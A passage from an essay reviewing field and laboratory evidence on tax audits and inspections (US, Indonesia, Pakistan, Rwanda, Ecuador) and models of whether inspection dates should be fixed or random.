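A letter is much cheaper than a visit and can reach a firm that has moved, if someone forwards the post. *Heard it through the grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in an experiment with the US Internal Revenue Service. It covered 12,172 employers who seemed to be falling behind on the income and payroll taxes they withhold from wages, but not far enough behind for the agency to contact them routinely. The agency randomly assigned 4,209 to a visit from a revenue officer, 4,069 to a letter and 3,894 to no contact. The officers explained how tax collection works and asked some basic questions. Firms that still looked risky a quarter later got a second visit or a second letter.

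In the quarter after the visit, visited firms paid an average of $3,686 more than the control group. The share that paid anything was 12.9 percentage points higher than the control group's 58%. A year after the visit, the difference in average payments had fallen to $1,652. The letter had no detectable effect on average payments, though it raised the share of firms that paid anything by three percentage points for one quarter.

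The visits also seem to have affected firms that no officer visited. The average firm in the experiment shared its tax preparer, the person who fills in its returns, with 23 other employers. Those employers also began to pay more tax, but only three or four quarters later. The delay makes sense if preparers tell clients about the visit when they next speak. Boning and colleagues estimated this spillover at $12,258 per visit over the year, compared with $10,233 from the visited firm. They found no measurable spillover from letters.

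The spillover is the study's weakest finding. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about $1,000 to $23,000. The researchers also looked at six kinds of link between firms, including shared postcodes and common ownership, so one or two might look significant by chance. Still, the preparer result is at least plausible, and it suggests that shared accountants could have told firms in the control group about the Oslo inspections.

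| Contact | Extra tax per firm over a year | Cost per firm | Extra tax per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US visit, Boning and colleagues | $10,233 | $220 | About $47, or $102 with the preparer's other clients |
| US letter, Boning and colleagues | $322, not distinguishable from zero | $4 | About $80, equally uncertain |

Whether the visit or the letter gives better value depends on whether the spillover is counted. If it is left out, the letter has the higher estimated return per dollar, but its true effect could easily be zero. If the spillover is included, the visit's estimated return is slightly higher, and Boning and colleagues don't claim to know which is better per dollar. For a tax office that cares about the amount collected and can afford both, the visit is clearly the better choice. It is also cheap compared with a full audit. Beer and colleagues cite average costs in the United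 States of $6,418 for a face-to-face audit and $564 for an audit by correspondence.

Boning and colleagues measured how much money firms sent in, not how much tax they reported owing, so their experiment can't show that a visit makes declarations more accurate. A firm could have declared every employee correctly but run out of cash before the deposit was due. The visit may then have persuaded its owner to pay the tax office before her other creditors. The experiment does show that a personal visit gets more attention than a letter.

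Other studies also found larger effects from in-person contact. Boning and colleagues mention an experiment in Colombia in which visits worked better than emails, and emails better than letters. Bjørneby and colleagues cite Italian evidence that on-site audits of small businesses changed later declarations more than desk audits did.

Letters did much better in Indonesia. In *Location Matters*, Dong, Satyadini and Sinning (2025) sent three kinds of letter to randomly chosen businesses from a group of 12,000 small firms registered with the tax authority. One letter stressed enforcement, one explained the tax rules, and one described what the government does with the revenue. The enforcement letter worked best, raising the share of firms that filed a non-zero return by nearly 40 percentage points and average tax payments by 40,000 rupiah (about $2.75) a month. Over a year, each dollar spent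 on these letters brought in about $30 of extra tax.

The American employers had been paying but had fallen behind, and a reminder can't help an owner who has no money in the account. Many of the Indonesian firms had not been filing at all, and the sums involved were tiny. A letter may be enough to get someone to file and pay a few dollars. But the Indonesian authority could hardly check whether the reported income was correct, because it received no third-party reports of business income.

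Letters also had less success elsewhere in Indonesia. Dong and colleagues describe a 2020 World Bank experiment with 24,000 small businesses on Java, outside Jakarta, in which a deterrence message did not change the amounts that firms paid. In their own experiment, letters reduced compliance among Jakarta firms within 500 metres of a tax office. The effect weakened with distance and eventually became positive. Compliance near the offices had already been high. Perhaps owners there had expected a visit from an official, and a letter seemed mild by comparison. That is only a guess, but it would fit a model in which owners respond to the risk they perceive and can lower their estimate of it.

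The Indonesian experiment included no visits, so it doesn't show how visits and letters compare in an informal market. The American experiment compared them directly, but only among employers that were already registered with the tax agency and had a median of 14 staff. The Oslo experiment comes closest to testing honesty in a cash trade, but it included no letters.

### What continuous records add

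An inspector who counts the workers learns who is there at that moment. The staff register makes the visit useful for other days too, because the owner has to write down names and hours before she knows whether an inspector will come.

Many countries have done something similar for sales. Bjørneby and colleagues mention certified cash registers, which record sales in real time. These registers make it harder to falsify the books at the end of the year, because the owner would have to alter a record she isn't supposed to be able to change. But they record only the sales that staff ring up.

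Suppose a café makes 200 sales a day and rings up 150 of them. The day's log will be consistent and show no sign of the other 50. An inspector who buys a coffee and looks for the purchase in the log has a one-in-four chance of finding it missing. If he does this on five days, the chance that at least one purchase is missing is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. This assumes that the staff treat him like any other customer. If they ring up strangers and skip the regulars, he may find nothing however often he returns. The cash register therefore makes inspections more informative but does not replace them.

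Customers can do some of the inspector's work by insisting on a receipt, which forces the staff to ring up the sale. In *Bearing the burden*, Kotakorpi, Nurminen and colleagues ran a market experiment on tax evasion and third-party reporting. The reporting they observed fits a model in which some people mind lying more than others, perhaps combined with a wish to appear honest. If shopkeepers are similar, some will ring up every sale without being asked, and others only when the customer wants a receipt.

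But asking for a receipt takes some effort, and the customer usually gets nothing for it. An owner can also offer a discount for cash without a receipt, which gives the customer a share of the evaded tax. This puts the customer in much the same position as a restaurant worker who accepts undeclared pay. However, it is harder for a restaurant owner to collude with hundreds of diners, any of whom might report her, than with four employees she knows well. She may get around this by offering the discount only to people she trusts, so receipts probably make sales to strangers harder to hide than sales to regulars.

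When the buyer is another firm, inspectors can match the two sides' records directly. Almunia's *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* describes an experiment in Uganda that used value-added tax records to find transactions for which the seller and the buyer had reported different amounts. Letters went to the seller, the buyer or both. The correction rate was 23.8%, fourteen times the rate in the control group. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyer had received a letter, so some buyers evidently pressed their suppliers to make them.

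These letters gave the recipient a specific discrepancy to explain, which may be why so many firms responded, but most of the discrepancies remained. The method also can't check the last sale in the chain, because diners don't report their meals to the tax authority. At most, an auditor could use a restaurant's purchases to estimate its sales. The auditor could then question a restaurant that buys meat for 300 dinners a week and declares 150, but would miss the gap if the owner also bought half of the meat in cash.

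### Firms that inspectors cannot find

A tax office can inspect only the firms it knows about. It selects them from a list called the sampling frame. In Oslo, the tax office built this list by taking the relevant trades from the official business register and adding places licensed to serve alcohol. A salon that had never registered could not be selected.

Many firms on the list were hard to classify. In 2012, 55% of the firms that Bjørneby and colleagues analysed declared no wages. Some were dormant, others presumably consisted of an owner who worked alone, and a few may have been paying everyone in cash. The tax office had to decide how many of them to include, because inspectors were looking for companies that operated without declaring wages but would waste time visiting dormant ones.

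The visits had no measurable effect on whether a firm declared any wages. Between 2012 and 2014, the share of firms declaring wages rose from 43% to 51% in the group drawn for inspection and from 43% to 50% in the control group. Bjørneby and colleagues take this as a sign that the tax-evading firms had not been completely informal, since the improvement came from firms that already had someone on the payroll.

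Another possible explanation is that the experiment inspected too few of the firms that declared no wages. According to the study's figures for each stratum, a single group of 482 firms contained nearly two-fifths of them. The tax office drew only 4% of that group, and inspectors reached about three firms in it. If some of the others were paying a full staff in cash, the experiment had almost no chance of detecting it. The experiment is good evidence that visits increase reporting by small firms that report something, but very weak evidence about firms that report nothing.

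This gap may be small in Norway, but it is very large in Indonesia. Micro, small and medium-sized businesses produce about 62% of Indonesia's GDP, and Dong and colleagues note that the vast majority of small businesses are unregistered. The 12,000 firms in their study were therefore already among the more compliant. If 80% of the small businesses in a town were unregistered, a campaign of letters and visits that made every registered one perfectly honest would still leave four out of five declaring nothing.

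Inspecting only registered firms might even make matters worse by discouraging registration. A stallholder who registers can be picked for inspection, while a neighbour who stays unregistered avoids both the tax and the visits. Stronger inspections therefore give owners more reason not to register. None of these experiments measured whether owners reason this way, because they all began with a list of known firms.

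A tax office could reduce the problem by sampling streets instead of firms from a list. An inspector who visits every open business on a street doesn't need to know in advance which firms exist, and he can ask for a registration number along with the staff register. This would reach unregistered restaurants, but it would be much less likely to reach a hairdresser who works in her customers' kitchens or a mechanic who repairs cars out of sight in his own yard.

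## Why do some audits leave reporting unchanged or worse?

Even a firm that inspectors catch may keep reporting as before, as the Pakistani firms audited for value-added tax seem to have done. In Rwanda and the United States, some kinds of audit seem to have led taxpayers to declare less afterwards. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some much better supported than others.

### Audits that miss the hidden sales

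In 2012, Pakistan's tax authority picked firms for audit using confidential risk criteria, which taxpayers challenged in court on the grounds that they could be discriminatory. While the cases were pending, the authority had to draw firms by public computer ballot, so it selected nearly all of the country's audits from 2013 to 2015 at random. In *Detection Without Deterrence*, a revised version of their study, Best, Shah and Waseem (2021) compared the monthly returns of drawn and undrawn firms for almost five years after the first ballot. They made 46 comparisons across two ballots and eleven outcomes, such as sales, input costs and tax due. None showed a meaningful effect, and neither did a separate comparison of firms where auditors had found unpaid tax.

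In the first round, auditors found unpaid tax at 28.3% of firms, which together had evaded about 40% of what they owed. In each of the bottom three quartiles of firms by turnover, unpaid tax exceeded the tax declared. The top quartile, which paid more than 99% of the tax, had an evasion rate of only 6%.

In the first version of the study, Best and colleagues blamed the way auditors work. Auditors told them in interviews that they usually go through a return line by line, checking that the firm has applied the right tax rate, claimed only the exemptions and input costs that the law allows, and done the sums correctly. These checks can bring in money, but they don't uncover sales left off the return. A shopkeeper who has hidden half his sales and loses a dispute over an exemption therefore has no new reason to fear that the hidden sales will be found.

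The revised version puts less weight on the interviews. It describes the audits as comprehensive, with auditors visiting the premises and spending considerable time on the records, so firms probably did learn something. Best and colleagues argue that firms learned too little to change any decision. A business that buys from a registered supplier wants the sale on record because it can deduct the tax it paid from its own tax bill. Consumers cannot deduct the tax, so they lack this incentive. A wholesaler might therefore face a 95% chance of being caught if he hides a sale to another business and a 2% chance if he hides a sale to a consumer. If the penalty equals the tax, he should report a sale only when the chance of being caught is at least 50%. An audit that persuades him the 2% is really 4% would not change what he reports.

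If auditors have trouble finding consumer sales, they should find less evasion at firms that sell mostly to consumers. The audit results show this pattern, even after allowing for firm size. It seems unlikely that auditors find less because these firms evade less, given how easily the firms can hide a sale.

This still does not explain why Pakistan is different, because the S-shaped detection curve comes from Denmark, where audits did raise self-reported income. The explanation also fits poorly with the Pakistani firms that auditors caught. Those firms had misreported something the auditors could find, and most of them presumably could have been caught doing it again.

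### Catching evaders without collecting the money

A firm fears an audit only if it expects to pay the tax that auditors find. Pakistani firms paid less than 2% of the detected tax at the time of the audit, either directly or through smaller refunds. They could contest the rest before the tax authority and then before tribunals and courts. Best and colleagues cite a press report of 76,700 tax cases stuck in litigation, worth 1.77 trillion rupees. Best's *A Bird in the Hand*, a later version of their paper, reports in its abstract that the authority recovered 22% of the detected tax. The authority presumably collected the difference after the audits.

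The standard model shows how much this matters. To the audit probability a, the detection probability d and the penalty multiple k, add r for the share of the bill that the authority collects. A firm that hides one rupee of tax keeps it for now. With probability a × d it later gets a bill for 1 + k rupees, of which it pays r × (1 + k). For a risk-neutral owner, honesty is at least as good as hiding when

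a × d × r × (1 + k) ≥ 1.

With full collection (r = 1), this is the condition from the first section. The earlier illustrative numbers were a 5% audit rate, 40% detection and a penalty equal to the tax. With these numbers, the expected cost of hiding 100 rupees of tax is 4 rupees if the authority collects everything and 0.88 rupees if it collects 22%. The penalty needed to keep the owner honest rises from 49 times the tax to about 226 times.

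Now suppose the authority audits everyone and finds everything. The owner who hid 100 rupees gets a bill for 200 and pays 44, so he is still 56 rupees ahead. No improvement in auditing could make him honest. The authority would have to collect more or charge a penalty of at least three and a half times the tax. (The calculation assumes that every firm expects to pay 22% of its bill, penalties included. In reality some firms may pay in full and others nothing, and contesting a bill costs money too.)

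The firms' conduct suggests that they expected to avoid paying the tax. The authority charges more interest on contested tax than firms normally pay to borrow, so a firm that expected to lose its case would save money by paying at once. A few may have contested the bill because no bank would lend to them, but that can hardly account for 98% of the money. The deliberate evaders in Christiansen's Danish study also paid little of the tax assessed on them, and they did not report more afterwards. But people who refuse to pay a bill may be the kind who would ignore an audit anyway.

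After the random ballots, the authority went back to choosing firms by risk, this time with published criteria, so a firm could work out whether its chance of being drawn had gone up or down. Best, Shah and Waseem (2022), in a presentation also called *Detection Without Deterrence*, found no response to either change and concluded that Pakistan lacks the capacity to recover what its auditors detect. That conclusion is consistent with the result, but the audit backlog could also explain it, because firms that noticed the backlog had little reason to care whether they were drawn. In the first risk-based round the authority audited 884 of the 8,935 firms it drew, or about one in ten, compared with seven in ten in the first random round.

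There is also some evidence that audits in Pakistan can change behaviour. PIDE's *Tax Audits as Signals* (2025), a commentary from a Pakistani economics institute, describes another study, which used seven years of random income tax audits and a sample of 55,000 firms. The audits affected firms, but the effect depended on firm size. The same authority runs the income tax and the value-added tax, so if weak collection fully explained the value-added tax result, the income tax audits should have failed too, unless the authority is better at collecting income tax.

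### Do narrow audits backfire?

Rwanda's tax audits vary in scope. In a comprehensive audit, staff visit the company and examine several taxes and years, which takes almost seven months on average. A narrow audit takes about two and a half months and either compares documents the tax authority already holds or examines a single question, such as a refund claim.

*Do Tax Audits Have a Dynamic Impact?* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2021) matched 215 companies audited in 2015 with 4,287 unaudited ones that the tax authority's risk rules had flagged in the same way. It then compared the corporate income tax that both groups declared over the next three years.

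| Type of audit in Rwanda | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | +$15,377 | +$10,105 | +$36,394 |
| Narrow | +$1,327 | −$1,391 | −$766, not distinguishable from zero |

For narrow audits, the effects in the first two years almost cancel out, leaving a loss of $64 per company. The loss grows to about $830 if the third year is included. Kotsogiannis and colleagues suggest that some owners may have hidden income in a part of the return the auditor didn't check, and so learned that audits are less dangerous than they thought. These owners may report carefully for a year in case the auditor comes back, then hide more income when nobody does. Kotsogiannis and colleagues say they can't test this explanation with their data.

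The audit results do not especially support the plausible explanation that owners learn from an audit that auditors miss things. Narrow audits found that the average company had left 72% of its taxable income undeclared, compared with 59% for comprehensive audits. An owner who had just been caught hiding most of his income seems unlikely to conclude that auditors miss things, although he may have hidden more that the audit results would not show.

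The matching is also weaker evidence than random selection would be. It could not account for industry because companies described their business too inconsistently, with some claiming to be both footwear manufacturers and business consultants. The researchers also dropped 84 of the 348 audited companies with complete records because those companies had been audited in other years too, and the effects of the different audits could not be separated. The fall in the second year therefore comes from companies audited in only one year, and is little evidence of how owners behave when a second audit follows the first.

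The fall in reporting after narrow audits hardly matters financially. A narrow audit cost about $18,700 and uncovered about $9,000 in tax and penalties, so it would have lost money even if reporting had not changed. A comprehensive audit cost about $47,900 and brought in roughly $281,000, including $62,000 from higher declarations in later years.

### Audits by mail

In the 1990s, the US Internal Revenue Service conducted over 80% of individual audits in person, but by 2023 it handled about 85% by mail. Beer and colleagues cite a survey of people known to have been audited, in which most of those audited by mail said they had not been audited. Four in ten people who receive audit letters never answer them.

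In one comparison of self-employed Americans, in-person audits raised the tax people later reported by an average of 42% over two years if the audit began before they had filed the next year's return, and by 21% if it began afterward. Mail audits that began before the next return was filed lowered reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, while those that began afterward raised it by 26%.

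The last figure is hard to explain by mail audits being impersonal or narrow. A late letter is as impersonal as an early one, and Beer and colleagues note that neither feature fully explains the fall. They also checked whether early and late letters dealt with different issues, but this did not account for the difference. Most of the fall came from people who reported no taxable income or more than about $70,000. Beer and colleagues suspect a psychological cause but don't claim to know what it is.

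The losses are small, too. An early letter reduced reported tax by $71 in the first year and $127 in the second, while a late one raised it by $1,294 in the only year with data. About half of mail audits start early, so a simple average of the two totals gives a gain of roughly $550 per audit. Mail audits as a whole therefore probably still help.

Norway's letter audits reduced later claims. They asked for evidence of the deductions in doubt, which people without receipts could not easily provide. A narrow audit may work well when it covers the line that people misreport, but poorly when they can hide money elsewhere.

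### Does an audit make people feel safe?

Most of the evidence for the bomb-crater effect, in which people report less after an audit because they think another one soon is unlikely, comes from laboratory experiments. In Luigi Mittone's experiments, published in 2006, and in several later ones, participants paid less tax in the round after an audit. Researchers guessed that this belief explained the drop, but they had not tested the guess by asking participants how likely they thought another audit was.

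Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, ran an experiment in Vienna in which 273 people received an income each round and chose how much to declare. The tax was 25%, and anyone audited paid double on whatever they had hidden. In the basic version, the audit probability was 10% in every round. Participants saw a reminder of this on screen each time and could earn money by stating the probability accurately when asked. Even so, after an audit their average estimate of the probability fell by 4.3 percentage points, and the share of income they declared fell by 13.2 points.

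In a second version, participants knew only that the audit probability was between 5% and 15%, so being audited was now a reason to think it might be high. Their estimates of the probability still fell after an audit, but by only 2.2 points, and the drop in declared income was too small to distinguish from zero. In a third version, the audits targeted the tenth of participants who had declared the least. Declared income then rose by 19.2 points after an audit. Participants had learned that others were declaring more than they had thought, and that they could avoid the next audit by declaring more.

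Kasper and Rablen also found a statistical reason for the fall in the basic version. Someone who declares everything and is then audited can only declare the same or less in the next round, while someone who declares nothing and isn't audited can only declare the same or more. Both cases make audits look worse than they are, and laboratory participants often declare all or nothing. When the researchers removed these cases, the 13.2-point fall became a 7.3-point rise. This correction may go too far, since it drops the audited people who could only go down but keeps the audited people who had declared nothing and could only go up. With the same correction, participants' estimates of the audit probability still fell by 2.6 points.

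People seem to feel safer after a random audit, at least in a laboratory. Tax offices mostly audit people they suspect, which is closer to the third version of the experiment. In field studies, the average effect is usually positive and sometimes zero, as in Pakistan. If ordinary audits have a bomb-crater effect, something else usually outweighs it.

A fall in compliance after an audit should be easiest to see among people who pass, because they face no correction or fine that would make them comply more. In *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits*, Gemmell and Ratto (2012) compared British taxpayers audited at random with others who were not audited. Those found compliant later complied less, while those found non-compliant later complied more. Gemmell also reported in a talk that for some taxpayers the change was clearest after the auditor had reached a verdict.

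A taxpayer who passes an audit might conclude that he won't be audited again for a while or, if he was hiding something, that auditors are easy to fool. An honest but anxious taxpayer who had been leaving out expenses to be safe may also start claiming them once an auditor has approved his return. His reported tax would then fall even though his return had become more accurate.

Most later studies have not confirmed the result. Advani, Elming and Shaw applied a different method to a longer run of the same British data and found no fall in reporting among people who had passed their audits. The Norwegian and Finnish studies found no fall in this group either. However, Kasper and Rablen cite an earlier American study by Beer's team that did find one.

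The disagreement may come from the choice of comparison group, the same difficulty as in Norway. People who pass an audit are those who declared honestly that year, and some of them might have declared less honestly the next year even without an audit. In another laboratory experiment that Kasper and Rablen describe, participants who had declared everything in one round declared much less in the next, whether or not they had been audited. Given the later British result, the fall among people who pass is better treated as unconfirmed.

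### Moving the misstatement to another line

A taxpayer who can no longer hide one amount may misstate another. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies a case in Ecuador, where the tax authority compared companies' declared revenue with third-party information and notified those whose figures did not match. Most of the notified companies did not respond. Those that did amended their returns, and if the notice gave the authority's estimate of their revenue, they raised their declared revenue to match it.

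The companies also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue according to the working-paper version by Carrillo and colleagues. A company that admitted to another $10,000 of sales would have declared $9,600 of additional costs and $400 of additional profit. At an illustrative tax rate of 25%, it would have paid $100 more in tax instead of $2,500 more.

Many companies probably chose a cost figure that would cancel the new revenue, on a line where the authority had nothing to compare it with. Costs reduce tax, so a company would normally have claimed most of its real ones the first time. Some of the added costs may still have been real, because a company that hides sales may also leave out the matching purchases to make its books look plausible.

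Among the companies that replied to the notices, reported revenue probably became more accurate, but reported profit, which determines the tax, barely changed. An authority that looked only at revenue would have counted the notices as a success among these companies. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reports alone are unlikely to raise much more tax in poor countries, though they could help once authorities can also check more of the other lines of the tax return.

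These notices concerned returns that companies had already filed, so the study does not show how an audit affects the next year's declaration. It does suggest that researchers who find audited firms declaring more sales should check whether declared costs rose too. Best and colleagues checked both in Pakistan and found that neither had changed, so substitution cannot explain their result.

### Which of these explanations have researchers tested?

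Substitution has the most direct support, because the higher cost claims appear in the returns. The belief behind the bomb-crater effect has also been properly tested and supported, but only in a laboratory, and field studies show little evidence that the effect lowers reporting on average.

The Pakistani lottery is strong evidence that the audits did not work, but it does not show why. It randomized which firms were audited, but not how hard the auditors looked for unrecorded sales or how much of the bill the authority collected. Weak collection seems a better explanation than weak detection, since it could also explain why audits did not work on the firms that were caught. To test this, the authority could quickly pursue a random half of the firms with unpaid bills, then compare what the two halves declare in later years.

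The explanation for narrow audits is still a conjecture. Kasper and Rablen mention a laboratory experiment in which compliance fell after audits that were poor at detecting evasion, which is consistent with that explanation. But in Rwanda and the United States, the tax authority chose which taxpayers got the lighter audit, and the American results depend on timing in a way that nobody has explained.

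## Should inspection dates be fixed or unpredictable?

Participants in Kasper and Rablen's laboratory experiment felt safer after an audit, although the chance of another one had not changed. With fixed inspection dates, that feeling would be justified. A restaurant owner whose inspector comes every June knows in July that the next inspection is eleven months away. How much this weakens deterrence depends mainly on how long a violation leaves traces that a later inspection can find.

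### Every June, or a roll of the die

Suppose an owner gains g a month by misreporting, and getting caught costs her L in total, including back taxes and fines. An inspector comes once a year on average and finds every violation that has left traces.

Some violations leave no evidence, such as employing an unlisted dishwasher who has already gone home when the inspector arrives. If the inspector always comes in June, the owner reports honestly in June as long as the penalty L exceeds the gain g, and can misreport in the other eleven months without risk. If the inspector instead rolls a twelve-sided die each month and visits whenever it shows a one, misreporting still brings in g but costs L/12 on average, in every month. The inspector still makes one visit a year on average, but the owner now reports honestly all year if L exceeds 12g.

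A fixed date works better when the penalty is small. If L is 5g, the average loss under the die is less than half the monthly gain, so the owner never reports honestly. With a fixed June visit, the owner still reports honestly in June. An authority with weak penalties or very few inspectors may do best to protect one date or place and give up on the rest.

Other violations leave traces for a year or more, such as wages that the owner paid through the firm's bank account but did not declare. A June inspector can find anything that has happened since the previous June. An owner who misreports at all expects to be caught, so she may as well misreport all year. She then weighs a gain of 12g against a loss of L, and is honest when L exceeds 12g. The condition is the same when the die sets the date, because an owner who has misreported for a month may as well continue until the inspector comes,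 which takes twelve months on average. Unpredictable dates therefore deter these violations no better than fixed ones.

| How long traces last | Visit every June | One-in-twelve chance each month |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a month | Honest only in June, if L exceeds g | Honest all year, if L exceeds 12g |
| Three months | Honest from April to June, if L exceeds 3g | Honest all year, if L exceeds 12g |
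| A year | Honest all year, if L exceeds 12g | Honest all year, if L exceeds 12g |

Fixed inspection dates leave no gaps in coverage as long as the time between visits is no longer than the evidence lasts. If traces last three months, four fixed visits a year would cover every month, and the penalty L would only have to exceed 3g. Deciding visits by die roll would require only a quarter as many, but only if the penalty were four times as large.

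Each month's draw also has to be independent, so that a firm's chance of a visit doesn't depend on when it was last inspected. If the authority instead drew one month by lot each year for each firm, every firm would get exactly one visit, but a firm visited in March would know it was safe from inspection until January. On average, firms would have five and a half such safe months a year. Independent monthly draws avoid this, but they leave about 35% of firms without a visit in any given year.

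In these terms, the unannounced visits in Oslo suited a violation that disappears when the shift ends, and the staff register was a way to make its traces last. An ordinary tax audit is closer to the bottom row of the table. The auditor examines a return already filed, and bank statements and invoices from that year usually still exist. The audit date hardly matters, provided the taxpayer does not know when filing whether the office will check that return. Unrecorded cash sales are hard to find whenever the audit takes place.

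### Inspecting to learn and inspecting to deter

In the example, only the owner's behaviour matters, and the inspector's sole aim is to keep her honest. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) considers a regulator who also wants to know the current condition of what she inspects, perhaps because she has to decide whether an aircraft may fly.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random. Effort makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The regulator commits to an inspection policy at the outset and publishes what each inspection finds. There are no fines, so the firm works hard only to protect its reputation with customers.

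Effort today helps the firm only if the result survives until the next inspection. Suppose random events that can change quality arrive twice a year on average, and the inspector comes on the same date each year. The day after an inspection, the chance that quality will last undisturbed until the next one is 14% (e⁻²). A month before the next inspection, it is 85%. A restaurant inspected every June therefore scrubs its kitchen in May and neglects it in July, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". The regulator could inspect often enough that the firm had sufficient reason to work even the day after an inspection. But the firm would then have far more reason than it needed just before each inspection, and the regulator would be paying for that excess. A constant chance of inspection gives the firm the same incentive every day, which makes it the cheapest way to secure steady effort.

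If a regulator mainly wants information, and the firm has its own reasons to maintain quality, she should wait a set time between inspections rather than inspect with a constant chance. If she inspected last week, she already knows the firm's quality and would learn almost nothing from another visit now. Her uncertainty grows for a while and then levels off. Varas and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, whereas restaurant hygiene inspectors typically come at random.

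When both purposes matter, the best policy combines fixed and random inspection dates, and it is simple to run. After each inspection, the firm gets a fixed "holiday" from inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list, from which she draws at random regardless of how long each has waited. The policy becomes a fixed schedule if she inspects every firm when its holiday ends, and purely random inspection if the holiday shrinks to nothing.

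Unlike this regulator, a tax office can impose fines. Varas and colleagues expect direct monetary incentives to make fixed dates more attractive, because inspections would be less needed to motivate the firm, though they don't prove this. They also cite Edward Lazear's earlier finding that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise. This fits the small-penalty case above, where the authority could protect only June.

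### Breakdowns and breakthroughs

The best timing also depends on what the inspected party is supposed to achieve. According to a result summarized in *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), inspectors who can commit to a schedule create better incentives with random dates when the party must prevent a breakdown, and with fixed dates when it must bring about a breakthrough.

Take a bank manager who neglects risk controls, and suppose her neglect gives the bank a 5% chance of failing each month. An inspection that is due in a year threatens her only if the bank lasts that long, which has a probability of 54%. Suppose the inspector instead tosses a coin between inspecting now and inspecting in two years. The average wait is still a year, but a negligent manager now faces an inspection with probability 65%, the average of 100% and 29%. With a careful manager the bank survives, so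 the inspector carries out one inspection either way. She gets more deterrence for the same effort. (She could not literally toss a coin, because a manager who escaped the immediate inspection would know she had two years. A constant chance of a visit keeps most of the advantage without giving this away.)

In the example of a researcher on a grant, by contrast, a fixed date deters idleness just as well as the coin and requires fewer inspections on average. Suppose a hard-working researcher has a 5% chance each month of finishing the project, and an idle one never finishes. The idle researcher will still be there whenever the inspector comes, but the hard-working one may have finished, in which case the funder doesn't need to inspect. The chance that the funder has to inspect the hard-working researcher is 54% if the date is fixed at one year and 65% with the coin.

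Declaring wages honestly is not much like either case, because a false declaration does not usually put a restaurant out of business and a true one does not bring its dealings with the tax office to a good end. If the traces of misreporting last, fixed and random dates should therefore work about equally well, as in the bottom row of the table. Random dates may have a slight advantage if undeclared workers might report their employer, because each month of misreporting then carries a risk of exposure even without an inspector, much like the risk of a breakdown.

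### Why would an honest report need checking?

Achim and Knoepfle's own model includes self-reports. For example, a factory may have to keep its emissions below a limit. Careful maintenance makes compliance likely, but a filter may still fail. The factory always knows whether it is complying and reports its status to an inspector, who can check only by paying for an inspection. She can fine the factory, but only up to the point where it would rather close. Achim and Knoepfle look for the cheapest arrangement in which the factory always maintains its equipment carefully and reports truthfully.

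Under this arrangement, while the factory reports that it is complying, it pays no fines and the inspector visits at fixed intervals. If she found that the factory had lied, she would impose the largest possible fine. Once the factory reports a violation, inspections stop. The factory pays a lump sum immediately and a steady fine until it reports that the problem is fixed. Inspections then resume, with the first one a full interval after that report.

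The lump sum has to grow with the time since the last inspection. If it stayed the same, a factory whose filter failed the day after an inspection would not report the failure, because it would have plenty of time to repair the filter before the next inspection. The growing fine makes waiting to report expensive. Achim and Knoepfle compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary disclosure programme, which reduces penalties for firms that report violations early and suspends inspections until they comply again.

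Suppose full effort costs the factory 1 a year, the worst possible punishment is equivalent to a loss of 30, and interest is 10% a year. Suppose also that shocks such as equipment faults arrive twice a year on average, and that a factory making full effort is in compliance after 90% of them. Under their formulas, the inspector then visits after every 18 months of reported compliance. A factory that reports a violation pays a lump sum, which is zero immediately after a visit, about 2.5 after nine months, and 12 just before the next visit. It also pays 1.8 a year until it complies again.

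If shocks arrive twenty times a year instead of twice, the interval shrinks from 18 months to two and a half months. The factory's condition today then has little bearing on what the inspector will find later, so her visit matters only if it comes almost immediately. Achim and Knoepfle show that the cost of fixed inspections grows without limit as persistence disappears, and also at the opposite extreme, where effort hardly affects compliance for a long time. Fixed dates work best between these extremes.

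Random inspections are much cheaper in the same example. Visits at a constant random rate, averaging one every 16 or 17 years of reported compliance, would be enough at either rate of shocks. The contrast is extreme because the punishment equals thirty years' worth of effort, and few authorities can threaten a punishment that large. But Achim and Knoepfle prove that random visits at a constant rate always cost less than the fixed schedule. With random visits, an immediate inspection is always possible. Random visits also make the lump sum unnecessary, which leaves an honest factory better off and gives it more to lose by lying.

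The inspector doesn't use random dates because they gain her nothing in this model. The factory tells the truth, so she knows before setting out that the visit will find nothing, and she is tempted to skip it. If the date is fixed, the factory notices when she fails to appear, concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort, which leaves her worse off than if she had inspected. If the date is random, the factory can't tell a skipped visit from a day on which no visit was due, so she will keep to the schedule only if she doesn't mind which of the possible dates she goes on. But then she could pick one of those dates in advance and do equally well on average.

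This argument applies to an inspector without commitment, meaning one who is free to depart from her own plan. Achim and Knoepfle suggest two remedies. One is to have somebody else set the date, as in German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the financial supervisor BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The other is to oversee many firms, inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results. Firms then can't predict when they will be inspected, but everyone can see whether the inspector has kept to that share. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes such a database, which listed over 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. A tax office in effect uses the same solution when it announces how many firms it will draw and then audits that number.

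If declarations are truthful, a regulator learns nothing new from an inspection. Achim and Knoepfle conclude that honest self-reporting can therefore settle the trade-off between learning and incentives in favour of random dates, provided the firm knows its own state and can be fined. The inspector also has to collect the fines, which the authority in Pakistan mostly failed to do.

### Hidden hake in Chile

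Few studies can test these ideas, because researchers seldom know what happens on days when no inspector is present. Two studies have independent measures, one of whether stallholders sold a banned fish and the other of how much pollution was in the air. Because both concern conduct rather than self-reports, they show how people adapt to an inspection schedule but not whether their reports become more honest.

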